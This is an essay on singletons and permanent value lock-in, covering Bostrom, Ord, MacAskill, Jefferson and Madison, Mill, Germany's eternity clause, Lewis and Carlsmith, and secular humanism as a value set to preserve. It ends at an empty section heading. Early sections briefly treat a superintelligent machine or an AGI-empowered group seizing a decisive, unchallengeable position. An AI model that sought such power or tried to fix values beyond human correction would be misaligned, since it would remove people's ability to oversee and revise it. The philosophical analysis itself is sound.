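# Locking In Values Forever: Singletons and the Choice of What to Preserve

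## What a singleton is and what it means to lock in values

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and no rival can displace it. Value lock-in is an event after which those in power are very unlikely to adopt values from outside a narrow range. A singleton could make lock-in possible because the usual ways ruling values have ended (conquest, revolt, an heir with different ideas, the example of a richer neighbour) might not work against it. It could perhaps keep one set of values in place for millions of years. Philosophers disagree about whether any values deserve that and, if so, which ones and who would have the right to choose them.

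### Forms of the singleton

In set theory, a singleton is a set with only one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether a given power qualifies depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies or alien civilisations could reach it. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

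A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine, one whose abilities far exceed those of human minds, provided that no other entity could thwart its plans. Bostrom mentions the "transcending upload" as well, a human mind that has been copied onto a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent.

Some of the singletons Bostrom describes have no ruler. All sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures might come to accept the same basic values, and Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. A moral code might also enforce itself by telling its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, joining benefits even people who do not believe in it, and the code may spread to everyone. To form a singleton, the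 code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, so a universal taboo on cannibalism would not qualify. A singleton made of shared values would cease to exist if people gave those values up, but a world republic could survive even if its citizens changed their values every generation.

A singleton could also leave most of life alone. It might contain a great variety of people pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine might only enforce a few background conditions, almost unnoticed by the inhabitants. Bostrom therefore treats world government as one of many types of singleton. All of them can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party acts sensibly on its own account but all end up worse off. He thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and his case for a good one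 starts from this ability.

### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls the question open but thinks the hypothesis "more likely true than not", without giving a probability. Part of his evidence is the historical trend toward larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it will end in a single unit. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence would help a central power, while cryptography would hinder it. A singleton might form if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used it to stop others from catching up. Support for a singleton might also build slowly, or quickly after a catastrophe,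 as the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war.

The historical argument is suggestive at best. The series has only a handful of steps, and each earlier step left rivals outside the new unit, whereas the last would leave none. The word "eventually" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it is compatible with a world of many powers at any given date. Other people working on the future of AI take the alternative seriously. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Beren Millidge (2025) contrasts the singleton with what he calls "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AI systems compete in some economic or military equilibrium. He considers that case underexplored. The economist Robin Hanson reviewed a book by the philosopher William MacAskill in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). Hanson argues that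 even if future minds never die, it is easy to picture a decentralised world of competing immortals.

A singleton might last while its values change. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could be perpetually stable if security technology let it suppress every internal challenge, but a perpetual republic could still rewrite its laws each year. Values might also settle without a singleton. Hanson distinguishes lock-in by takeover, where an immortal power imposes its stable values, from lock-in by competition, where rivalry among many evolving entities in a stable universe makes the "fittest" values the most common. Disunity could also be locked in. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the example of independent groups sending out waves of space colonists in different directions, which might make global coordination permanently impossible.

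### Three definitions of lock-in

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) illustrates the general idea by comparing society to hot glass. The glass may at some point cool and set in a beautiful or a deformed shape, or it may shatter, depending on what happens while it is still hot. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes this comparison and counts the theory of history behind it, "early plasticity, later rigidity", among the book's contentious claims. The comparison doesn't define what it would mean for a society to have set, and definitions differ on this point.

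Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's long-term potential, writes that losing that potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These futures are extinction, a collapse civilisation cannot recover from, and a dystopia it cannot escape. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described one such dystopia as "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has taken global power and forced people into extremely constrained lives. Ord and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, both describe lock-in in terms of what people are able to change. For Ord, it happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The forum's entry *Value lock-in* is stricter, requiring that the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

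Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by probability rather than ability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still treats the weather, or the DNA of future people, as random. Global value lock-in occurs when powerful actors could have ended up with many different values, but now all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The lock-in can end before civilisation does, so long as it lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

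Suppose an observer gives each of twenty ideologies a 5% chance of guiding the powerful a million years from now. Ten years later, every powerful actor holds one of just two of these ideologies, and the observer gives each of those two a 49% chance. Lock-in has happened, although nobody yet knows which of the two will prevail.

MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows but still finds the term awkward. "Notable" uncertainty can't be sharply separated from the ordinary kind, and "lock-in" suggests that things stop changing, when what matters may be which of several paths the world takes. If either the United States or China became the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligence, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, yet the long-run future could still be better or worse because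 of which country had become dominant. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur, if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes how good one should expect even the distant future to be.

The definitions differ in how they treat a ruler who could change course but never will. Suppose she does not age and her machines obey only her. She could repeal any law or hand power to a parliament, and nobody could stop her, but she never does because she is content with her creed and meets no one who argues against it. Under Ord's definition, whether the creed is locked in depends on whose abilities count, because she can change it and her subjects can't. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject his definition because it requires specifying which entities have which options,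 which is hard to do for a being built to dislike certain changes. Under their own definition, her creed is locked in from the moment the informed observer could foresee that it would stay. MacAskill agrees, and thinks that rulers who could alter society but won't are among the central cases the concept should cover.

If the dictator is instead undecided, she may one day give up power or rethink her values, so a wide range of futures stays open. By the probabilistic test, lock-in may well not have happened yet. MacAskill still considers her rise to power persistently path-dependent, a concept that covers lasting shifts in the odds that fall short of lock-in. A dictator may well want to entrench her rule, and she has less occasion to reflect because she never has to listen to anyone who disagrees.

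The probabilistic definition of lock-in is easier to work with than the one based on ability, because it depends only on what will probably happen. But, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit, it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess from the settled views of a society that has reflected for a very long time and remains willing to change its mind. The odds of change may be equally low in both cases. The definition based on ability does not distinguish them either, since a ruler content with their current values is as able to change as the reflective society is. The ruler and the society differ in how they would respond to a good argument they had not yet heard.

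### What exactly might stay fixed

Locking in "values" can mean quite different things. The broadest version fixes a religion or an ideology that governs how everyone lives. A narrower version fixes a few prohibitions and leaves the rest open. One could instead fix a procedure by which people go on changing their minds, such as voting, or fix who holds power and let them do as they like. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four goals that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) could preserve, and their examples roughly match these four kinds: reverence for some particular religion, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, democratic decision-making, and always doing what some particular group of humans would have wanted. The last example differs slightly from fixing who holds power, because AGI could follow the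 group's wishes even if its members were not in power or even alive.

Rulers and values can change independently. A theocracy might elect new clergy every four years and never alter its doctrine, while an immortal monarch might convert from one faith to another. Holden Karnofsky's definition on his blog Cold Takes covers both kinds of permanence, with lock-in fixing "who is in power or which religions/ideologies are dominant". MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime, and he treats a value system's procedures for revising itself as part of that system. He seems right about what ultimately matters, but in practice a group may lock in power first. He notes that it could begin by securing only its own rule and start to fix specific laws later.

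Prohibitions are sometimes a modest choice. Many groups could agree, for example, that a weapon able to destroy civilisation must never be used. But a rule that must never be broken needs a completely reliable enforcer, which might also be able to do a great deal else. Even a single prohibition can have broad effects. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine libertarians who set up very long-lasting constraints against interference with individual freedom, which would settle a large part of politics. The three writers also find it plausibly good for an institution to resist every change except those that come from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. To do this, the institution might need some of the same mechanisms that would preserve a creed.

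### Realism, antirealism and moral uncertainty

How bad it would be to lock in the wrong values depends partly on what moral judgements are. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond. The diamond would consist of carbon even if everyone believed otherwise, but its value of $1000 depends on opinion, because it would be worth more if we all thought it was. Realists think cruelty would likewise be wrong even if everyone believed otherwise.

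Antirealists deny this. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth; the philosopher A. J. Ayer, for example, thought that calling stealing wrong is just expressing disapproval of it. Error theorists hold that moral judgements do aim at truth but are never true, much as an atheist regards statements about God's love. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on us, as the diamond's price does.

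Moral uncertainty, by contrast, means not knowing which basic moral principles are right, even when one knows all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone who thinks it 49% likely that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and who could give a human a tiny benefit by massively harming those animals. Acting only on the more likely view, that the animals lack moral standing, seems reckless. Many philosophers therefore favour hedging, which considers both how wrong an act might be and how likely it is to be wrong. If a slight wrong counts as 1 and an atrocity as 1000, a 51% chance of the slight wrong has an expected wrongness of 0.51, while a 49% chance of the atrocity has an expected wrongness of 490. Critics reply that rival moral theories share no common scale for such numbers. Some, including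 Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that uncertainty about basic principles affects what one ought to do.

A moral realist thinks that everyone could support a set of values and still be wrong, so locking those values in could make the mistake permanent. Continued inquiry might correct it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that if some form of realism is true, institutions that keep doing philosophy might end up behaving very similarly despite very different starting points. Their thesis that a wide variety of values could be made stable would then hold only for institutions that refused to look into certain questions. A realist who accepts this has most to fear from a lock-in that stops inquiry. But an institution could inquire forever without finding the moral facts, because we could all be wrong about facts that don't depend on our minds.

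Non-objectivists do not believe in an independent moral truth that could draw later generations back from a bad start. On their view, people who later abandon today's values may simply have come to care about other things. This gives people now a stronger motive to protect what they care about, but no independent fact to cite against successors who feel differently. Lock-in can still be a mistake by the standards of the people who bring it about, if they would have chosen otherwise after more thought. Error theorists can want to prevent a lock-in even though they cannot strictly call it wrong.

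Under moral uncertainty, the longer a government fixes its values, the higher the stakes. Suppose a government is 90% sure of its creed and gives a 10% chance to a rival view on which the creed is an atrocity. If it imposes the creed for ten years and then reviews it, it risks ten years of atrocity. If it fixes the creed for a million years, the chance of atrocity is still 10%, but the atrocity would last 100,000 times as long. The good that the creed would do if it were right grows by the same factor, so length alone is not a reason to reject permanence. The argument for review is that new reasons may turn up in the meantime, and its strength depends on whether the reviewers will judge better than the people who wrote the creed.

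## Whether one generation may bind the next: Jefferson, Mill and C. S. Lewis

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison, a member of the new United States Congress, that one generation has no right to bind another. His argument in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) starts from the principle "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy its produce without owning it, so the holder has to pass it on undamaged. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlived him, he might use up the income of several generations to come, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson thought a society has only the combined rights of its members, so a generation can't leave such debts either.

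Jefferson believed nobody had asked before whether one generation may bind the next. But the historian Herbert Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls much of the letter commonplace and traces its main idea to seventeenth-century natural-law writers. Jefferson's attempt to calculate when a generation's authority runs out is more unusual.

### The nineteen-year limit

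Jefferson first imagines a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die exactly 34 years later. At 21 they may bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. Because real generations overlap, he then proposes that a commitment should lapse once most of the people who were adults when it was made have died.

To find out how long that takes, Jefferson uses a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which lists 23,994 deaths by age. He supposes that 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. He calculates that this society would always have 348,417 people over 21, with 10,675 reaching that age each year. Half of the adults alive on any day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounds up to 19 years.

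Dividing 348,417 by 10,675 gives an average of 32.6 more years of life at age 21, close to the 34 in Jefferson's simpler example. The limit is much shorter because most adults are already well past 21. If everyone died at 55 and adults were spread evenly over the ages from 21 to 55, half of them would be over 38 and would die within 17 years. Since the population stays the same size, new adults replace the dead one for one. A law therefore expires at about the time when half the adults living under it were too young to have a say when it was passed.

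Jefferson applied the limit to public debt first. He imagined an earlier generation of Frenchmen borrowing money in Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", paying nothing for 19 years and then 12⅝% of the loan every year for ever. (This is equivalent to 5% compound interest, because a debt of 100 growing at 5% for 19 years reaches about 253, and 5% of 253 is roughly 12⅝.) He thought their successors would owe nothing. He then extended the argument to every law and constitution, saying that each expires after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

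Jefferson denies that the power to repeal laws is enough to leave later generations free. The people can't all assemble, their representatives are chosen unequally, factions take over the councils, and bribery and private interests sway their decisions. A bad law can therefore survive for a long time even though a majority would vote it down. This argument anticipates the modern dispute over whether lock-in depends on what people are able to change or on what they probably will change, and Jefferson cared about the second.

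But his limit depends on people dying. If everyone lived to 81, the same simplified arithmetic would give 30 years. If nobody died, it would never give an end date, so it sets no limit on an ageless ruler. His principle is more useful here, because people who arrive later are also among "the living" and have the same claim to the earth.

### What the living owe the dead

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790). He agrees that the idea is a great one but doubts that it fits "the course of human affairs". If nature gave the earth to the living, he argues, it gave them only the earth in its natural state. The dead drained the fields and built the roads, and whoever enjoys these improvements owes something in return. He adds that some debts benefit posterity more than the borrowers, such as debts incurred to repel a conquest, whose evils would last for generations,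 and probably the debt the United States then carried from its war of independence. In place of the time limit, he proposes that the burdens one generation passes on should not exceed the benefits.

His other objections are practical. A constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, would encourage factions to form around each renewal, and might leave the country without a government if renewal failed. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would lapse with them. People would fight over who should own what, and as the date approached, property would lose value and people would see less reason to work hard.

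Madison also saw a problem with Jefferson's reliance on majorities. He argued that 51 people have no natural right to command 49, and that the right comes from an agreement everyone must originally have accepted. People who come of age later took no part in that agreement, so either they accept it tacitly by not objecting, or every law needs unanimous consent again whenever someone reaches adulthood. Jefferson's scheme also needs tacit consent, since someone who turns 21 the day after a vote has to live under the result for nearly 19 years.

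This is a good reply to the 19-year rule, but it gives less support to permanence. Madison infers consent "where no positive dissent appears", and silence is evidence of consent only where people could have spoken up. The test of benefits against burdens has a similar weakness, because someone must judge what counts as a benefit. If the founders have also fixed their successors' values, the successors will judge by the founders' standard. Modern defenders of the United States Constitution also use the argument. In the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman presents the Constitution as one of the improvements for which the living owe a debt. That worry is smaller in this case, because Americans can still amend the Constitution and argue about whether it was an improvement.

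### Mill on infallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for keeping that kind of dispute open. He argues that anyone who forbids an opinion because it is false assumes that his own certainty is the same as absolute certainty. Yet every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd. The same causes that make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. The court that condemned Socrates for impiety was probably sincere in finding him guilty.

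Mill considers the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be mistaken, and nobody says they should therefore do nothing, so they may suppress a harmful doctrine on the same terms. He answers that acting on an opinion because people have had every chance to refute it and have failed is different from assuming it is true in order to stop them from trying. The freedom to refute an opinion is what justifies us in acting on it. Even Newton's physics, he says, would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. Physicists did question it, and in the twentieth century they replaced it for high speeds and strong gravity.

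Some people defend protecting a creed from challenge on the grounds that it is useful rather than true. Mill replies that a creed's usefulness is also a matter of opinion, and needs just as much discussion as its truth.

Mill had no objection to a value lasting even a million years if it lasted because it kept surviving criticism. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and thought one could almost measure human well-being by the number and importance of the truths that were no longer contested. But he also thought that people who never hear a doctrine challenged forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means, so he wanted teachers to supply artificial opponents once the real ones had gone.

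A law that anyone may criticise but nobody may change is a harder case. It silences no one, so it doesn't assume infallibility in quite Mill's sense. But Mill attributes human progress to our ability to correct mistakes, in practices as well as opinions, and citizens who win the argument against an unchangeable law still have to live under it. His reasoning therefore counts against such a law too, though less strongly than against censorship, because people who are free to criticise the law may eventually persuade enough others to overturn it.

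Mill himself thought that politics needed something settled. In his *Essays on Bentham and Coleridge*, he observes that every lasting state has had some fixed point that its people held sacred. Where discussion was free, they could lawfully dispute it in theory, but nobody expected it to be shaken in practice. A state whose people constantly fight over its foundations, he thought, is close to civil war. He expected the fixed point of future societies to be individual freedom together with political and social equality. This kind of permanence depends on common consent and would end if people withdrew it.

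### Germany's eternity clause

West Germany wrote a fixed point of this kind into law. Parliament can amend most of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) with two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. But Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, prevents any majority from passing amendments that affect the country's division into states, the states' basic role in legislation, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable and commits the country to human rights. Article 20 establishes a democratic and social federal state, in which all public authority comes from the people and the law binds the government.

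The drafters had seen a democracy abolish itself legally. The constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's previous democracy, put no limit on what a two-thirds majority could change. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the Reichstag used such a majority to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. A clause on paper can't stop a coup, but it means the people behind one can't credibly claim to be acting lawfully, and it gives judges and officials a legal reason to refuse to obey.

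Jefferson and the German drafters both distrusted legislatures but drew opposite conclusions. Jefferson wanted laws to expire because he feared that representatives would fail to repeal bad ones, while the drafters feared that representatives would repeal the essential ones. In its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the people had never given their representatives a mandate to change these principles. On this account, the clause limits representatives on the people's behalf, much as a trust deed limits a trustee.

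By Jefferson's count, though, the Basic Law expired in 1968. State parliaments ratified it without a referendum, and anyone who was 21 at the time would now be about 98. The closest thing to an answer to his objection is Article 146, under which the Basic Law ceases to apply on the day that a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The drafters meant the Basic Law to last only until the country was reunited, but Germany kept it at reunification in 1990, along with an amended Article 146. So the people may be able to replace even the provisions that their parliament can't amend. The court left open whether a new constitution would also have to respect dignity, freedom and equality.

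Mill would have had mixed feelings about the arrangement. Germans may argue in print that the eternity clause is a mistake, but Article 21 allows the court to ban parties that seek to abolish the free democratic order, and it banned two in the 1950s. The clause has lasted only as long as people have chosen to uphold it, and each new generation of judges and voters could have rejected it. C. S. Lewis considered what would happen if later generations could no longer come to think differently.

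### Lewis's Conditioners

In 1943 Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, gave the lectures that became *The Abolition of Man*. He was attacking a school textbook that treated statements of value as reports of the speaker's feelings. Lewis held that there is an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and that the great traditions of East and West all recognise it. He argued that we can't derive this law from facts, because "this will preserve society" is a reason to act only if society ought to be preserved. We can't derive it from instinct either, because our instincts conflict and we need some other standard to choose among them.

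Lewis argues that humanity's power over nature is always a power of some people over others. An aeroplane gives power to those who own it or are allowed to use it, and it may be used to bomb others. Each generation also has power to shape the next, but children have always resisted, and Lewis is grateful that real children defeated the educational schemes of Plato and Locke. He then imagines one generation learning, through eugenics and a perfected psychology, to make its descendants exactly what it pleases. Everyone who lives afterwards is subject to that generation. They may have marvellous machines, but "we have pre-ordained how they are to use them". Within the dominant generation, a small minority, whom he calls the Conditioners, will make the choice, so a few hundred people will rule billions.

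Parents and teachers have always influenced the young, but Lewis thinks the Conditioners would have more power and would not be bound by the values they taught. A Roman father who taught his son that it was sweet to die for his country believed it and was bound by it himself. Lewis compares him to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. The Conditioners would treat conscience as a product they could make in any form they chose. Lewis compares them to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

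Lewis argues that the Conditioners will have no standard for choosing which values to give later generations. They can't appeal to duty, because they have to decide whether people should go on feeling any. They can produce a dozen different ideas of the good, but it would be absurd to use one of them to judge the rest. They can't appeal to the survival of the species, because concern for posterity is another feeling they could keep or remove. Lewis concludes that they will be left with "I want" in place of "it is good", and will act on impulses that nobody ever claimed were justified. Which impulse is strongest will depend on heredity, digestion and the weather. Humanity will have conquered nature, but natural accidents, acting through the Conditioners, will determine what humanity becomes.

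Lewis says the Tao "admits development from within", so he was not arguing for a frozen moral code. He compares this development to a great poet changing a language that he loves and has mastered, and contrasts it with an outsider redesigning the language for commercial convenience. He disagrees with Mill about foundations. Lewis thinks an open mind is useful on lesser questions but "idiocy" on ultimate ones. Mill would ask how we know which questions are ultimate, and Lewis admits that it can be hard to tell legitimate criticism from the destructive kind.

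Lewis's scenario also exposes a gap in Mill's defence of free discussion. If the Conditioners produce people who will never doubt the official values, they can leave every opinion legal, because there will be no critics to censor.

### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man* (2024), takes Lewis seriously because he thinks people alive now might end up in the Conditioners' position. Advanced AI could let them steer future values, and even voters in a worldwide democratic election on how to do so would be a tiny fraction of the people affected. He then asks how much of Lewis's argument holds if moral realism is true and how much if it is false.

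If moral realism is true, Carlsmith largely agrees with Lewis. People who don't believe in the moral law might give their descendants terrible values. Even if they chose well, they would see themselves as imposing a preference, whereas a believer would be passing on a truth that binds both generations. Carlsmith leans towards antirealism but isn't confident of it. He thinks the best objection to realism is that we seem to have no way of detecting moral facts, but he notes that mathematics and consciousness raise similar puzzles. He therefore wants humanity to remain able to notice moral facts if there are any.

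If realism is false, he thinks most of Lewis's case fails. "Unless there is an objective morality, we are all tyrants or slaves" is a reason to hope that an objective morality exists, but not evidence that it does. Believing in it anyway would not free anybody, and rulers who wrongly thought themselves legitimate might be slower to notice their own tyranny. The charge is also too broad. If shaping someone's values without an objective standard is tyranny, then every antirealist parent is a tyrant. Parents can't escape the charge by respecting the child's own values, because a small child hardly has any yet.

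Carlsmith concedes that this leaves antirealists with a real problem, because they need to tell moral teaching from conditioning but can't say that only teaching aims at moral truth.

Part of his answer is that creating a person differs from changing one. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. You have decided what values the next person will have, but you haven't altered an existing person's brain against her will. Most of our influence on distant generations is like this, because our actions affect which people will be born.

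Carlsmith also rejects the idea that Bob is less free because somebody chose his values. Everyone's values have causes, and Bob can reason for as long as he likes without anyone threatening him. If you learned today that a powerful being had created you because you would pursue your present goals, you would be just as able to quit your job as you were yesterday. Carlsmith thinks Lewis is mistaken to treat freedom as if there were a fixed amount of it, so that whatever the creator uses is lost to the created.

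Carlsmith also rejects Lewis's claim that the Conditioners would have nothing to guide them. If they had to decide whether to make people love cruelty, they could refuse because they love joy and can see that the change would destroy it. Lewis would object that this love is itself one of the things they are deciding whether to keep. Carlsmith replies that they are using their present love of joy to choose between two possible futures, and that there is nothing confused about that. People who think values are part of nature can still care deeply about them.

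This seems right about how the Conditioners could choose, but it doesn't show why anyone else should accept their choice, which is why Lewis wanted a law above "rulers and ruled alike". Believing in such a law doesn't guarantee decent treatment, though, since inquisitors believed in one too. Carlsmith argues that even if there were true values, it would still be wrong to force them into people's brains. Whether it is acceptable to influence people's values depends on whether they consent, understand what they are agreeing to and can leave, and on how the influence works, since offering someone a thought experiment is different from editing their neurons. Realists and antirealists can both accept these norms. The norms may also apply to AI systems, if those have moral standing, because developers train them by repeatedly adjusting a mind that already exists, which is closer to rewiring Alice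 than to creating Bob.

The norms are harder to apply to people who don't exist yet. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Nobody has brainwashed the copies and they are glad to be alive, but Carlsmith still regards this as a possible form of tyranny. Their contentment can't settle whether it is, because the dictator arranged for it. Lewis's worry about the power of one generation over all later ones applies here without assuming moral realism.

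Carlsmith thinks that deliberately influencing the future's values can be legitimate in principle, but that humanity is nowhere near wise enough to do it yet. If one group holds back, other people will shape those values, or chance and natural selection will. Nature has no intentions, so it can't dominate anyone the way a dictator can, but it also produced smallpox and dementia, and he sees no reason to prefer it in every case.

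## Secular humanism and its rivals as values to preserve

Someone who wanted to fix values for the distant future could choose secular humanism, which grounds value in human welfare, reason and freedom, without appeal to the supernatural. Its supporters have restated their principles several times since 1933, so we can see how much has stayed the same.

### What humanists affirm

In 1933, thirty-four people, including the philosopher John Dewey and several Unitarian ministers, signed what the American Humanist Association calls *Humanist Manifesto I*. They held that the universe had no creator, that human beings emerged from nature, and that the purpose of life is to develop one's personality fully in this world. Paul Kurtz and Edwin Wilson wrote the Association's *Humanist Manifesto II* in 1973. A much shorter successor, the Association's *Humanism and Its Aspirations*, followed in 2003.

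A second series began at the first World Humanist Congress in Amsterdam. Humanists International's *Amsterdam Declaration 1952* offered humanism as a third way between revealed religion and totalitarian systems. The organisation replaced it with the *Amsterdam Declaration 2002* and then with the *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022).

Humanists have consistently trusted reason and science to find out how the world works, denied that morality needs a divine source, and wanted everyone to have a chance at a full life. They have changed their minds about much else, including economics. In 1933 the signatories declared that "a socialized and cooperative economic order must be established". Kurtz and Wilson were open to other economic systems and proposed to judge each by whether it increased well-being. By 2003 the association asked only for a just distribution of resources and of what people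 produce.

The first signatories, in 1933, also thought of humanism as a religion, and believed it was essential to establish one suited to the age. Kurtz and Wilson thought people who reinterpret religion this way often keep its old dependencies. The 1933 signatories barely discussed individual liberty, but it became central after the Second World War. The delegates of 1952 affirmed a right to the greatest freedom compatible with the rights of others, and Kurtz and Wilson listed civil liberties in detail, including rights to euthanasia and suicide.

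Humanists have also broadened their view of who matters morally. The 1952 delegates wrote only about human beings. In 2002 their successors added a duty of care to future generations and a responsibility for the natural world. In 2022 they extended the duty of care to "all sentient beings".

### Freezing a creed that keeps changing

If a singleton had adopted the 1933 text and never amended it, it would still be enforcing a planned economy that later humanists did not think their principles required. If it had adopted the 1952 text, it would have no stated duty to animals. Even the 2003 text could become outdated, because the association wrote in it of finding wonder in "the inevitability and finality of death", which would make little sense to people who no longer aged.

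One could instead lock in a core and let the details change. Humanists International suggested this division in the 2022 declaration, which called the commitment to human well-being "ageless" but its particular opinions open to revision. But the core has changed too. Adding all sentient beings changed whose well-being matters, a larger change than a new opinion about how to promote it.

Or one could preserve only the habit of revising beliefs in the light of evidence, though humanism might then turn into something else. The 1933 signatories did not rule out realities that nobody had yet discovered, so if good evidence for a god appeared, their successors would have to become believers to be consistent. Many humanists would probably accept this, since they regard atheism as a conclusion drawn from evidence. But they would then be preserving a method of inquiry and whatever beliefs it led to.

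The revisions also depended on events that a singleton might prevent. Kurtz and Wilson called the first manifesto "far too optimistic" and cited Nazism, police states, wars, and the demands of women and minority groups for equal rights. Humanists learned from these developments, which they had not planned. A secure world government with no rivals could prevent wars, but it would also have fewer occasions to discover its own mistakes, so it would need to protect its critics deliberately.

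### The case for humanism

Humanism is open to evidence, which gives it an advantage over a creed that includes a fixed account of the universe. A ruler who had permanently adopted the physics or biology of any past century would have built its errors into education and law. Humanists also don't ask anyone to accept a prophet's testimony, so people from any background can examine their arguments. Their values still aren't scientific. The 1952 delegates admitted that science can provide means but can't determine our ends, and no experiment shows that each person has worth.

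The protection of dissent seems to me the weightiest consideration, and it needs no agreement about God.

 

Kurtz and Wilson's list of liberties includes religious liberty and the legal right to oppose the government. Catholics and Muslims could go on worshipping and trying to convert their neighbours under a humanist order that honoured these liberties. If humanism were false, people would still be free to say so and to persuade others.

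This advantage also limits what a humanist could consistently lock in. Kurtz and Wilson wrote that the state should not "espouse a single ideology", and Humanists International said in 2022 that it had no wish to impose its view on all humanity. A ruler who made secular humanism the world's permanent official creed would therefore violate its principles. A humanist could still want a world authority to guarantee free inquiry and individual rights. Kurtz and Wilson hoped for a world order under a "transnational federal government", but they wanted it to respect cultural pluralism.

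### Who would have to live under it

Religious believers have good reason to doubt that even this arrangement would be neutral. The 1933 signatories thought the time for theism had passed, and in 2003 the association wrote of accepting "our life as all and enough". A Christian or Muslim who expects another life thinks this leaves out the most important fact about how to live. Religious liberty protects adult believers fairly well, but schools are a harder case. Humanists want education without indoctrination, yet a school that teaches children to test every belief against evidence sides against parents who think some truths call for faith.

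There are many such parents. Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025), in *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, a study for the Pew Research Center, drew on more than 2,700 censuses and surveys. They estimate that 75.8% of people identified with a religion in 2020:

| Group | Share of world population, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% |
| Muslims | 25.6% |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 24.2% |
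| Hindus | 14.9% |
| Buddhists | 4.1% |
| Other religions | 2.2% |
| Jews | 0.2% |

Not all of the world's 1.9 billion religiously unaffiliated people are humanists. Some answer "nothing in particular", and 1.3 billion live in China, where many people who claim no religion still honour their ancestors or visit temples. Convinced humanists are therefore a minority, though nobody knows how small. Being a minority doesn't make them wrong, and the numbers keep changing, so a singleton that chose its creed by majority would get an answer that depended on the date of the vote. Among adults under 55 in the countries surveyed, 3.2 people had left religion for each person who had joined after a childhood without it. But the unaffiliated are older on average and have fewer children than Christians, Muslims or Hindus.

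Nonhuman beings would also have to live under a locked-in secular humanism. The 2022 declaration gives every human a right to the greatest possible freedom, but gives other sentient beings only a duty of care. It doesn't specify how much harm to an animal a human pleasure can justify. If some machines became conscious, they would presumably be owed care too, but the right to freedom would not cover them.

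### The values AI systems express

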